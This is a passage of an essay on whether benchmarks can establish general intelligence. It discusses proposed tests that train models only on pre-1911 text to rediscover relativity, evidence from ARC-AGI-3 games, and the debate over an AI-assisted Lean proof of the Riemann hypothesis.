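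Some new frames are much easier to find. A program that tried short formulas for the temperature of a mixture would soon find the one that subtracts 80 for each kilogram of ice, and this might lead it to look for heat that the thermometer doesn't show. Bennett suggests that a learner should prefer the least specific hypothesis that still meets its requirements. In experiments with binary arithmetic, this improved generalisation by 110–500% over preferring the shortest hypothesis. The result illustrates how a good rule for choosing among hypotheses can help, though binary arithmetic is very different from physics.

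Searching within a frame and changing it therefore differ in degree, though the difference can be enormous. This weakens the claim that language models' structure prevents them from changing frames. If the ability to change frames depends on how well a system guides its search, better training or more computing power might provide it, and only experiments can show whether they do.

### Whether the two abilities come apart

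A narrow system can clearly perform well without being able to build new abstractions. A chess program, for example, can search millions of positions per second without evaluating whether chess is the right game to play. The argument needs the fifth premise to hold for systems that do well on a wide range of benchmarks, which is less obvious.

The robot experiments by Wang and colleagues provide some evidence. GPT-5.6-sol did much better with Claude Opus 5's routines than with its own, so it could use good routines better than it could build them. But building routines for a robot is at most a modest form of building new abstractions, and the result comes from one model on one set of tasks.

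The conclusion also depends on reading "establish" as "prove". One possible system with perfect scores and no ability to build frames is enough to show that scores can't prove general intelligence. High scores could still be good evidence of it if such systems are rare, but nobody knows how rare they are. The argument as it stands therefore rules out proof, which few careful people would claim, and leaves open how strong the evidence is.

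### A child, an accountant and a theorem prover

Learning to count illustrates the criterion. Many two-year-olds can recite the numbers up to ten, but if someone asks them for three toys, they hand over a random handful. Over the next year or so they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Usually between three and a half and four, they realise that the last word in a count gives the number of things, and can then apply this to larger numbers.

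If a concept need only be new to the thinker, this child seems to meet the criterion easily. Adults supply the number words, but the child has to work out what they mean. The psychologist Susan Carey argues that the child builds a concept they didn't have before. Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel held that children have the principles of counting from the start and only need to match words to them. So even in the most familiar case, psychologists disagree about whether a learner has built a concept or already had it, and testers have the same problem with language models.

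The child also shows that recognising that a concept is inadequate and building a new one are separate abilities. A three-year-old who grasps number probably doesn't first notice that her old concepts fall short. If the criterion requires both abilities, as the second premise suggests, she may meet only half of it.

Another test case is an accountant who is good at her job, raises a family and speaks two languages, but hasn't had an original idea in thirty years. Any sensible definition of general intelligence includes her. Defenders of the criterion can say that she is still able to build new concepts, and they have decent evidence, because she built them as a child and has the same kind of brain as people who still do. We have no comparable evidence about a machine that has never built one.

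But some people do lose most of their ability to build and keep new concepts. After surgeons removed parts of his brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of facts or events, and he learned very few new words. He still scored above average on an IQ test, held conversations and did crosswords. He might have formed a new idea during a conversation, but he could hardly have kept it for later use. It would be strange to say that the surgery had taken away his general intelligence, so this ability doesn't seem strictly necessary for it. If general intelligence requires only having had the ability in the past, then what a language model learned during training could count too.

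Finally, a system could prove one famous conjecture after another using only definitions already in textbooks. It would be better than any human mathematician at a very hard job. Zahavy and Misra could say that it only searches an existing frame, and they might be right. But mathematicians who mostly solve other people's problems are no less generally intelligent than those who build theories. We call them generally intelligent partly because they can also cook, argue and find their way around a strange town, so we would want to know what else the system could do.

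It also matters whether the system failed to build new concepts or didn't need any. A long proof may contain dozens of intermediate definitions, and mathematicians would have to read it to see whether anything in it helps with other problems. They could also give the system a conjecture that seems to need a new idea, though it is hard to know whether it does until someone has solved it.

### The strong claim and the weaker one

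People who make this argument may be defending either of two claims. The stronger claim is that a system must be able to recognise inadequate concepts and build new ones to be an AGI. The weaker claim is that this ability is important and that benchmark scores mostly don't measure it.

The argument depends on the strong claim that general intelligence requires the ability to build new abstractions. If a system could be generally intelligent without this ability, the argument would not show that a benchmark must test for it to establish general intelligence. Contamination and shortcuts would still be separate reasons to doubt benchmark results.

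How plausible the strong claim is depends on the definition of AGI and on whether the concepts must be new to humanity or only to the system. The claim follows almost directly from Bennett's definition, because some human scientists build new concepts, but not from the definition in OpenAI's Charter, because a system could outperform people at most paid work without inventing a concept. If AGI means matching a well-educated adult, it can't require concepts new to humanity. It might require concepts new to the system, since a system that could never form any would be limited to those it got from its designers and its training. Molaison is a difficult case even for this weaker requirement, and models that work out the rules of unfamiliar games may already meet it.

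The weaker claim doesn't depend on any of this. Whatever people call the system, a laboratory that wants to hand a field of research over to it needs to know whether it would notice if the field's questions were the wrong ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a review from August 2026, lists identifying important questions, rather than merely tractable ones, among the things human scientists still do better.

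The weaker claim could be wrong, because the models with the highest benchmark scores might also be the best at building new concepts. Researchers could find out by giving many models tests that hide the frame and checking how well ordinary benchmark scores predict the results.

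## Tests that train a model only on the past

A model trained on much of the internet has general relativity in its training data, so nobody can test whether it would have produced the theory independently. Researchers could run that test on a model trained only on text written before the theory. Misra has suggested such an experiment, but people mostly associate the idea with Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Google DeepMind.

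### Which theory, and which year

Hassabis has described the test with different theories and cutoff years. The version in a 2025 TIME profile has no cutoff year, and the system must come up with general relativity using only the information Einstein had. At a conference in September 2025, he chose special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, and a cutoff of 1901, according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025). In Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), an interview, he chose general relativity, which dates from 1915, and a cutoff of 1910.

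The version most people quote, general relativity with a cutoff of 1911, comes from a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, but it didn't replace the others. Hassabis returned to special relativity and a cutoff of 1901 in an interview that appeared in June in 新浪网's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), while *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) again gives 1911.

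He has also given different accounts of what passing the test would mean. In September 2025, he said a pass would show that "perhaps we're nearing an AGI". In the interview with Manyika, he wanted several examples of invention before he would consider a system a candidate, followed by exhaustive testing for flaws. In New Delhi, he said "If that is possible, that would be AGI", according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

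The cutoff year determines which part of the discovery is left for the model to make. In special relativity, light has the same speed for all observers in steady motion, so they can disagree about whether two events happened at the same time. By the end of 1900, Henri Poincaré had questioned absolute simultaneity and Joseph Larmor had published much of the mathematics. A model with a 1901 cutoff could have been trained on both men's work and would mainly have to work out what it implied.

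A complete library of text up to 1911 would include the principle about gravity and acceleration that Einstein published in 1907. Zahavy regards inventing that kind of premise as the leap that language models can't make, so a test of that leap would need training text that stops before December 1907. A model trained on text up to 1911 would still have to come up with the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time, as Einstein did in 1912, and find the equations of general relativity.

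### Keeping later knowledge out

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe how hard it is to keep later information out of a model. They trained their model, talkie, on English text from before 1931. Some documents in such a collection have the wrong date, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes, so the team wrote a program to detect and remove documents with anachronistic phrases. An early version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The larger version they released contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

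Even a very good filter may not remove enough misdated text. The team used 260 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. If 0.1% of them came from misdated documents, that would be 260 million tokens, or 2,600 books of 100,000 tokens each. A filter that caught 99% of these books would miss 26, and a single popular introduction to relativity among them could invalidate the test.

Later knowledge can also get in after the team has chosen the books. Modern AI systems turn scanned pages into text better than older software does, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts. To teach talkie to hold a conversation, the team had one Claude model rate its answers and another chat with it, which they acknowledge makes its behaviour less authentic. A modern judge could be a bigger problem in a test of scientific discovery, because it could give higher ratings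 to answers that resemble modern physics.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One check measures the probability a model assigns to a description of each event. Models trained on old text generally assign lower probabilities to events after their cutoff, but according to the paper this is not enough to rule out leaks, so a second check tests whether the models can recall each event. A model might pass both checks and still have been trained on text about relativity, so testers would need similar questions about later physics.

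### Evidence and hints

A model also needs evidence that may be missing from its training text. In 1902, for example, Philipp Lenard reported that brighter light knocks more electrons out of a metal but doesn't give each electron more energy. His finding helped lead Einstein to propose that light comes in packets. Testers would have to tell a model with a cutoff of 1900 about Lenard's finding.

But the testers' choice of evidence can give away part of the answer. Physicists in 1911 had many unsolved problems. If the testers mention only that Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, they have already picked out a problem that needed a new theory of gravity.

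A control could test whether the model proposes a new theory only when one is needed. In the 1840s astronomers had a similar problem with the orbit of Uranus, but they solved it by finding a new planet, Neptune, without changing Newton's law. Testers could give the Uranus problem to a second model, trained in the same way on text from before 1846. If both models proposed a new law of gravity, the first model's success with Mercury would be less impressive.

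Testers could also let the system request evidence, and supply any measurement that scientists of the time could have made. A realistic test would have to include misleading measurements, such as the ones of fast electrons that Walter Kaufmann published in 1906. They seemed to contradict special relativity, but Einstein kept his theory.

### Scoring a theory that is almost right

Some theories are hard to mark as right or wrong. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes an example from before special relativity, when physicists thought that light travelled through a medium called the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent light along two perpendicular paths to detect the earth's motion through the ether, but they did not find the expected difference in travel time. To explain this, Hendrik Lorentz proposed that the ether existed but that objects moving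 through it became shorter in the direction of travel.

The factor is √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. The earth moves around the sun at about 30 kilometres per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so v²/c² is 0.00000001. A length of 11 metres, roughly the path length in the experiment, would shrink by about 55 nanometres, just enough to cancel the expected difference.

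By 1904 Lorentz had developed this into a theory with essentially the same equations as Einstein's. A model that produced Lorentz's theory would pass if judged only on its predictions, but fail if it also had to give up absolute time. It seems better to score the equations, the new concepts and the predictions separately. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, suggests also considering how simple a theory is and how much it explains, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026).

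All-or-nothing scoring would also have given Einstein no credit in 1913, when he and his friend Michele Besso used an early version of general relativity to calculate the extra shift in Mercury's orbit and got 18 arcseconds per century instead of 43. Einstein already had the idea of curvature but not the right equations.

### The models trained so far

Several groups have trained models on old text, though not always to test discovery. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) used GPT-1914 to imitate the style of the period. *History LLMs* describes a family of models that reflect how people saw the world before the First World War. In the Machina Mirabilis project, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained GPT-1900 to test whether it could arrive at modern physics. AlphaNeural's *gpt1905 d34* describes a later version whose training text covers Planck's early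 work but not special relativity.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1914 | 1914 | 0.774 billion | 26.5 billion |
| Hla's later version | 1905 | 3.29 billion | about 40 billion |
| History LLMs | 1913 | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

Hla gave his model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also described Einstein's elevator thought experiment, which illustrates the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. Once, when asked about the photoelectric effect, the model suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's packets, but it didn't develop the idea. Most of its attempts failed, and Hla reports that it usually imitated the language of old physics without understanding how the phenomena were related.

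The elevator was a very large hint because it contains much of the physical insight the model was supposed to have. This makes the failures more striking, but a success would have been weaker evidence that the model could reach that insight itself.

talkie can't take Hassabis's test, because people had written a great deal about relativity by 1930. Levine and colleagues suggest later discoveries as targets, including Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation and a 1942 patent for photocopying. The results they report are about something more modest. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few programs in the programming language Python and asked them to write others, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, a model had a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward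 in the alphabet. It wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

This is some evidence of generalisation, because the model seems to have learned that decoding reverses encoding. That idea isn't a new abstraction, since people were using ciphers long before 1930.

### Why small models say little about the method

GPT-1900 is too weak for its failure at relativity to mean much. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that GPT-1900 got 23.9% on a set of difficult school science questions (also called ARC, but unrelated to ARC-AGI), where random guessing would get about 25%. talkie got 35.6%. Some of the questions may require knowledge from after 1900, but a good physics student in 1900 could have answered many of them.

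The amount of text is one likely reason. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, 375 times as many as Hla's later version. Text quality also matters. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on scanned books transcribed by conventional software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%.

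The team also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computing power, to separate the effects of the text from those of the method. The twin did better on average. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar at basic language and arithmetic. Old text can evidently teach a model some general skills, but bad transcription and different subject matter may still hold it back.

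Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would be much better than talkie, but nobody would expect the original ChatGPT to make a discovery like general relativity. Developers could also train a historical model to reason by having it solve problems in the mathematics and physics of its time. This would need less old text, but the problems could leak later ideas.

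A small model's failure is weak evidence against its training method. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that the method could produce new physical concepts if it had enough text. If a small historical model would fail 99% of the time even when the method has this ability, and every time when it doesn't, a failure lowers that chance only to 9.9%. Testers should first check that a model can solve ordinary physics problems of its period, because a failure to arrive at relativity would then be more informative.

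### Planets without a law of gravity

In July 2025, Keyon Vafa, Mullainathan and two colleagues ran a smaller experiment that used simulated planetary orbits instead of old books. They trained a model on the orbits and looked for signs that it had learned Newton's law of gravity. They knew exactly what was in the data, so the model couldn't have picked up the law from a textbook.

Johannes Kepler had found mathematical regularities in how planets move, and Newton later explained them with a single law:

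F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r².

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The same law applies to every planetary system and explains why an apple falls.

The model learned to predict the planets' positions well. Vafa and his colleagues then gave it a little extra training to predict forces, and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. The program found a different, wrong law for each group of planetary systems. If the model had been using Newton's law to predict positions, it should have needed little help to get the forces right.

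A model could predict orbits without knowing the law behind them. If a planet on a circular orbit has moved 10° in each of the last five steps, it will probably move another 10° in the next, and predicting this doesn't require the concept of a force. An ellipse is more complicated, but a model can still learn its shape and how the planet's speed changes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can predict very accurately without building the concept that explains its predictions.

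It is much weaker evidence about whether AI could discover gravity. The model was small and saw only orbits, and its training didn't reward it for finding one law that worked everywhere. An agent that could write down theories, compare planetary systems and look for a common explanation would have a better chance. According to 张, Mullainathan himself thinks AI introduced small new abstractions when it solved a mathematical problem in May 2026.

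### Luck, human failure and known answers

A single success could be luck. If one answer in a thousand resembles a later theory by chance, a researcher who reads 2,000 answers has an 86% chance of finding at least one. Hla's separate pulses might be such a match. Testers can guard against this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and having the system choose its own best answer. They should also ask it to calculate something from its theory, because a correct value for Mercury's orbit is much harder to produce by chance than a vague remark about light.

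Nearly all people would fail the test too, including almost every physicist alive in 1911. But in the interview with Manyika, Hassabis defines AGI by all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, not those of a typical person, and says we can't be sure we have built it until it matches everything we know the brain's architecture can do. On that definition, failing to come up with relativity counts against a system being AGI, though it is almost no evidence about whether the system matches a well-educated adult.

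The blog post *The Einstein Test*, by novawritesforall, objects that a test with a known answer can only measure rediscovery, and that a look-up table containing general relativity would pass. But someone would have to put the theory into the table, which the training cutoff is meant to prevent. If no later knowledge has leaked in, the discovery is new to the system. The known answer also makes scoring possible.

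The blog post is more convincing when it says that the equations alone don't show how a system found them. Testers could keep a full record of the system's work and then give it problems that its theory should solve. This would show whether it could use its new concepts, though perhaps not whether it thought about them as Einstein did.

A test that asked a model for new discoveries would not need a training cutoff. In the interview published by 新浪网, Hassabis says that a system able to find special relativity could then propose extensions of string theory or hypotheses about dark matter. He adds that checking any such theory would take a lot of time and experiments, so it might be years before anyone knew whether the system had succeeded.

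### Many discoveries instead of one

Testers would learn more from testing a model on many discoveries than on relativity alone. They could train a model on text from before 1900 and give it 40 problems that people solved over the next few decades, from small improvements to existing machines to blood groups, continental drift and relativity. For the later discoveries, they could also give the model the relevant results that came before each one.

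A test with 40 problems could show a large difference between two models that both failed at relativity, if one solved 25 problems and the other solved three. Using many problems would also reduce the role of luck. A model with a 5% chance of getting any given problem right by accident would pass a one-problem test 5% of the time, but its chance of getting at least ten of 40 right would be less than one in 10,000 if the accidents were independent. They might not be, because one misdated encyclopedia in the training data could contain many of the answers.

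The testers would also have to decide how difficult each discovery was. One clue is how many people made it independently, as when several botanists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance around 1900. Another is how long the problem had been open. Neither clue is reliable. For example, a problem may stay open for decades only because hardly anyone is working on it. Historians could rank the discoveries before the models took the test, but they would know how each one turned out, and an idea now taught in school can look much easier than it was.

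## Evidence from games and mathematics in 2026

Researchers can't remove later knowledge from the strongest models of 2026, but they can examine what those models produce in unfamiliar games and on open problems. In each case, they can check whether the model created a concept, whether the concept made new problems solvable, and whether anyone reused it.

### Astra's notation and tools

GPT-6 Astra wrote notes to itself in a compact notation while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, which it eventually solved almost perfectly. In one game, s5i5, the player can change the lengths of coloured mechanisms, and one of Astra's notes reads "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)". According to ARC Prize, the note matches each operation to the position of its control. The numbers 9 and 14 stand for colours, so apparently clicking cell (39, 4) shortens the colour-9 mechanism, clicking (49, 18) rotates something,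 and clicking (59, 11) lengthens the colour-14 mechanism. Astra could then write a plan such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" without repeating where the controls were.

A shorthand is an abstraction only if it makes further problems solvable. This shorthand rests on a real abstraction, because Astra reduced a screen of 4,096 coloured cells to a few parts and the operations that change them. But programmers have described systems by their states and operations for decades, and Astra's training text must contain many examples. ARC Prize has seen similar but less precise notes from other models.

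The notation probably helped on later levels, but how much is unclear because ARC Prize doesn't report any runs in which Astra couldn't use it.

In PRO-LONG, a separate harness that let it write and run code, Astra built programs that read the board, modelled the state of the game, searched for solutions and planned moves. It began the maze game tu93 with only a navigation program and later added programs for combat and patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened. Astra extended its model of the game as it found more to explain, which is a modest version of noticing that one's concepts are inadequate. The game made this easier than usual, because a patrol that catches the player is hard to overlook.

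Astra kept its notes and tools within a game and built on them. ARC Prize describes the tools as made for each game, and reports no case in which Astra used one in another game. It would have had little chance to do so in the standard harness, because a model's notes last only for the game it is playing. Testers could give Astra its notes and programs from ten games before it starts an eleventh, and compare how many moves it needs with and without them. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with robots, giving one model different libraries of routines.

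### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The designers of a game already know its rules, but nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted. For a million, that square root is 1,000.

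Riemann linked these errors to the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every s for which ζ(s) is zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The numbers with that real part form the "critical line". If a zero had a real part of 0.6, the error in estimating the number of primes below x would sometimes be around x^0.6, which is about 4,000 when x is a million.

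On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers a generalisation to a wider family of functions. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, reports that the release consisted of 175,187 files with 17,374,215 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and a four-page note in place of a paper. Dozens of people rebuilt the proof on their own machines. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified it as correct.

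They could do this so quickly because experts had written Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis years earlier, and a program only had to check whether the new proof established that statement. There was therefore no verifier gap. Lean can determine whether 17 million lines prove a theorem, but it can't determine which of their definitions are worth keeping.

### How the proof works

Alpöge describes his proof as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. Stepanov's method counts zeros of polynomials. The polynomial (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3, because both the polynomial and its derivative are zero there. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting a double zero as two, a triple zero as three and so on. If we can construct such a polynomial with a fivefold zero at every solution of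 some equation, that equation has at most 20 solutions.

This is hard to imitate with whole numbers because nobody can differentiate them. In a note quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge explains that he and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Several lifts in a row could stand in for a multiple zero. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which Alpöge expected to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs."

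A written version of the proof by Liu (2026), *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, makes it possible to see why the length matters. Liu uses m lifts, where m is the smallest power of two that is at least √x. For x = 1,000,000, that is 1,024. The proof then estimates a certain determinant, which is a kind of volume, from above and from below. If there are more primes of a certain type than expected, the upper estimate falls, and a longer chain makes it fall further. The upper estimate can't be less than the lower one, so, apart from some small terms,

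excess ≤ E ÷ m.

The excess is how far a weighted count of these primes exceeds its expected value. E is an error term that grows only like a tiny power of x. With about √x lifts, the excess is at most about x^−0.5. A zero with real part 0.6 would make it reach about x^−0.4 for some arbitrarily large values of x, so no such zero can exist. If the chain had only x^0.25 lifts and nothing else changed, the calculation would rule out only zeros with real part above 0.75.

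The choice of length is therefore essential, but it may have been easier than it sounds. Anyone who wants a bound of 1/√x from a formula that divides by m has a good reason to try m = √x, and Alpöge adds, "what else could it be?" Replacing multiple zeros with theta lifts seems a bigger step. Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting and that the ideas there "led us" to the chain, so he and Claude share the credit. He also writes that Claude surprised him tens of times near the end and "far outpaced" him.

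The chain does well on all three questions. It combines known operations in a way that was apparently new, and helped solve a problem that had been open for 167 years. Others then reused it. On November 29, Liu and the company AxiomMath each released a paper that applies the same strategy to the zeta functions of other number systems, such as the numbers a + b√2, where a and b are fractions. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) notes that AxiomMath's result still depends on three published theorems.

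These new problems are closely related to the old one, and people chose them. It would be more impressive if a model used the chain to solve a problem in another area of mathematics without anyone suggesting it.

### Whether the proof needed new mathematics

Few people expected any of this in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters expected a solution in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. According to Zador in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. In October, five weeks before the proof came, Tao said that AI still couldn't touch the problem and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress on it around 2050.

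According to Zador, mathematicians' early impression is that existing kinds of mathematics were enough for the proof. Liu's version supports this, since it runs to about 700 pages and cites only existing results. But this contradicts only the first half of what Tao said in March. The proof may well contain a new connection between areas of mathematics.

Zador, who is not a mathematician, made a map with Claude's help to see how many fields a proof draws on. He sorted about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields by title and topic. He then assigned each file in five Lean proofs to a field, based on the names of the file and the results inside it. Two of the proofs, one of the Riemann hypothesis and one of a result about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, came from work with AI. People had found the other three, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

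The map gives two numbers for each proof. The first is the effective number of fields it covers, which equals the actual number if the steps are spread evenly across fields and is lower otherwise. The second is how often a step in one field relies on a step in another. The Riemann proof scored highest on both, with an effective 12 fields and 29% of its links crossing between fields.

Five proofs are too few to show that AI proofs are generally broader than human ones. The sorting was automatic, and cruder for Fermat's Last Theorem and the Navier–Stokes result than for the other three. The Riemann files may also develop a lot of background material that a shorter proof would take from a library. Mapping a shortened version would show how much of the breadth the argument needs.

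Even a perfect map of this kind couldn't show whether the proof contains a new concept, because Zador's fields come from existing papers and the method has to assign every step to one of them. The method would have classified the first paper on negative numbers as arithmetic.

Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. A proof is a path through a tree of possible arguments, but there are too many to try in turn, so Claude must have had some way of picking out promising ones. The comparison doesn't explain how Claude did this, and it might have used concepts it had formed itself.

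### An earlier AI proof that experts have unpacked

Before AI apparently proved the Riemann hypothesis, it proved the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the real parts of the zeta function's zeros all stay at or below some fixed number less than 1. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that AI had already shown that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the critical line, so no real part is larger than 7/8. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) credits AI with the proof and says that human experts have unpacked it, unlike other recent AI proofs. One mathematician called the implications "staggering".

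*Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains the argument and extends it. The proof uses an average built from cubic theta series, a special family of symmetric functions. A zero too far to the right makes two sums large together, and the proof limits how often this can happen. The first version gives a bound of 11/12, and a modified average lowers it to 7/8. The later paper lowers it again and proves that its final bound is the best its system of comparisons can give.

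So other mathematicians could read this proof, change parts of it and test how widely the method applies. Within weeks, however, Alpöge's proof had made the bound obsolete for the zeta function, so the method now matters mainly if it helps with functions that Alpöge's proof doesn't cover. It is also unclear whether the method's central idea is a new concept or a skilful use of old ones, and being able to follow the proof doesn't settle that.

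### If hard problems don't need new concepts

These results may mean that mathematicians were wrong about which problems need new concepts. If existing tools were enough for the Riemann hypothesis, they may be enough for many other famous problems, and a system that can't build new concepts might still solve most of them. The ability to build them would then matter less than people assume when they argue for judging AGI by it.

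This weakens the claim that hard problems require new concepts, but not the premise that people have solved some problems only by creating new concepts. Whether a solver needs a concept depends partly on how much it can search, so a computer can solve the mutilated chessboard problem without the idea of counting colours. Claude may similarly have managed without a concept that a human mathematician would have needed, though it took 17 million lines.

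But the chain of theta lifts counts against this reading too. It is made of old parts, but so is counting the colours on a chessboard. The early verdict on the proof supports the claim that it contains no new kind of mathematics, but not the claim that it contains no new abstraction. McBurnett reports that Alpöge considers the lack of the right concepts to be the real lesson of the proof, and that he takes a hard problem as a sign that mathematicians are still thinking about it in the wrong terms.

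### If solving and understanding have come apart

Another reading is that AI has separated solving a problem from understanding why the answer is right, which used to go together. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede report that many mathematicians are deeply unhappy with AI's recent results. Some of the reasons are practical, such as the fear that nobody will need mathematicians any more, or the complaint that companies announce solutions without waiting for the usual review. De Toffoli and Duede think the more fundamental reasons concern what counts as a proof.

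This reading resembles Chollet's argument about chess. When only people could solve such problems, a solution was good evidence that somebody had understood something new. It is weaker evidence if the solver can find a solution without understanding anything new.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said after the Riemann announcement, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett). De Toffoli and Duede question whether a proof that nobody understands serves the purpose of a proof. They write that for most of history people had to grasp the key ideas behind a theorem to prove it and could then share those ideas. Any reader could in principle check the argument without trusting anyone else. A formal proof makes every step explicit, so a machine can check it, but it may give people no insight.

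Mathematicians had faced some of these difficulties before AI. Fukui points out that the classification of the finite simple groups is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and that no referee read the whole. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem with a computer check that no person could do by hand. People understood the overall strategy in both cases, but nobody could explain the Riemann proof in full when Alpöge released it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics around it.

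These objections are about what people understand, so they don't rule out that Claude built concepts. It might have formed a useful one that no reader has yet recognised in the 17 million lines. Zador suggests that we feel we understand something when we have a theory small enough to run in our heads. If so, a concept could be too large for us and still be an abstraction for a machine. We could find out by checking whether the model reuses the concept and whether it makes other problems easier.

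### Getting concepts out of the proofs

Reuse inside a proof is one clue that researchers can measure. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) examined 96 projects from OpenAI's released library of AI-written mathematics. He calculated how much shorter each proof would be if it proved every repeated piece once and then referred back to it. For example, if a 100-step argument appears in five places, proving it once and citing it five times would take 105 steps instead of 500, a saving of 395. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the available saving, compared with 73% in Mathlib. At those rates, the 500 steps in the example would fall to about 378 for OpenAI's proofs and about 212 for Mathlib.

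Even among proofs that call no automated tools, the figures were 55% and 86%. Aryal also found that intermediate claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. The lemmas a model states are therefore not necessarily worth reusing.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because people have spent years polishing Mathlib so that others can build on it, while OpenAI's proofs only had to be correct. Many first drafts by human mathematicians would also do badly. Aryal's figures don't cover Alpöge's proof.

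Five days after that proof's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, had shortened it to about 300,000 lines. A compact edition has 112,827 lines, about one for every 154 in the original. Models can evidently help shorten proofs as well as write them. The reduction may come partly from deleting repetition and partly, more interestingly, from finding better intermediate definitions.

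Others are trying to explain the argument. According to McBurnett, Michael Rubinstein directed several AI models in writing a 265-page account, and later a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Jimmie Adriazola produced a 73-page account that marks the steps accepted without verification. Fukui reports that Rubinstein's 265-page account relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Three mathematicians have proposed a public collaboration to produce a proof that people can read.

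Fukui calls the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding it an "understanding debt". He argues that it matters because methods spread only through minds, so nobody can apply the chain of lifts to another problem without understanding why it works. The two papers of November 29 suggest that this claim is too strong. Their strategy spread to new number systems in nine days, before the mathematical community had absorbed the original, and Liu acknowledges help from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with reasoning and checking. But Liu evidently understood enough to write 700 pages, so the method didn't spread without any human understanding.

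An earlier episode shows what an expert can add. In the summer of 2026 Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made a large advance on a related problem. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* reports that the mathematician Youness Lamzouri confirmed the result by a more intuitive method and got further. The references in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) show how quickly the work moved. In August Alpöge and a co-author showed that more than two thirds of the zeros are simple (not multiple) and lie on the critical line. Lamzouri published a new proof in September, and by October another paper had raised the figure to 67.35%. Lamzouri compared Claude to big machines that dig up a treasure, whereas archaeologists dig carefully to learn how it came to be buried there.

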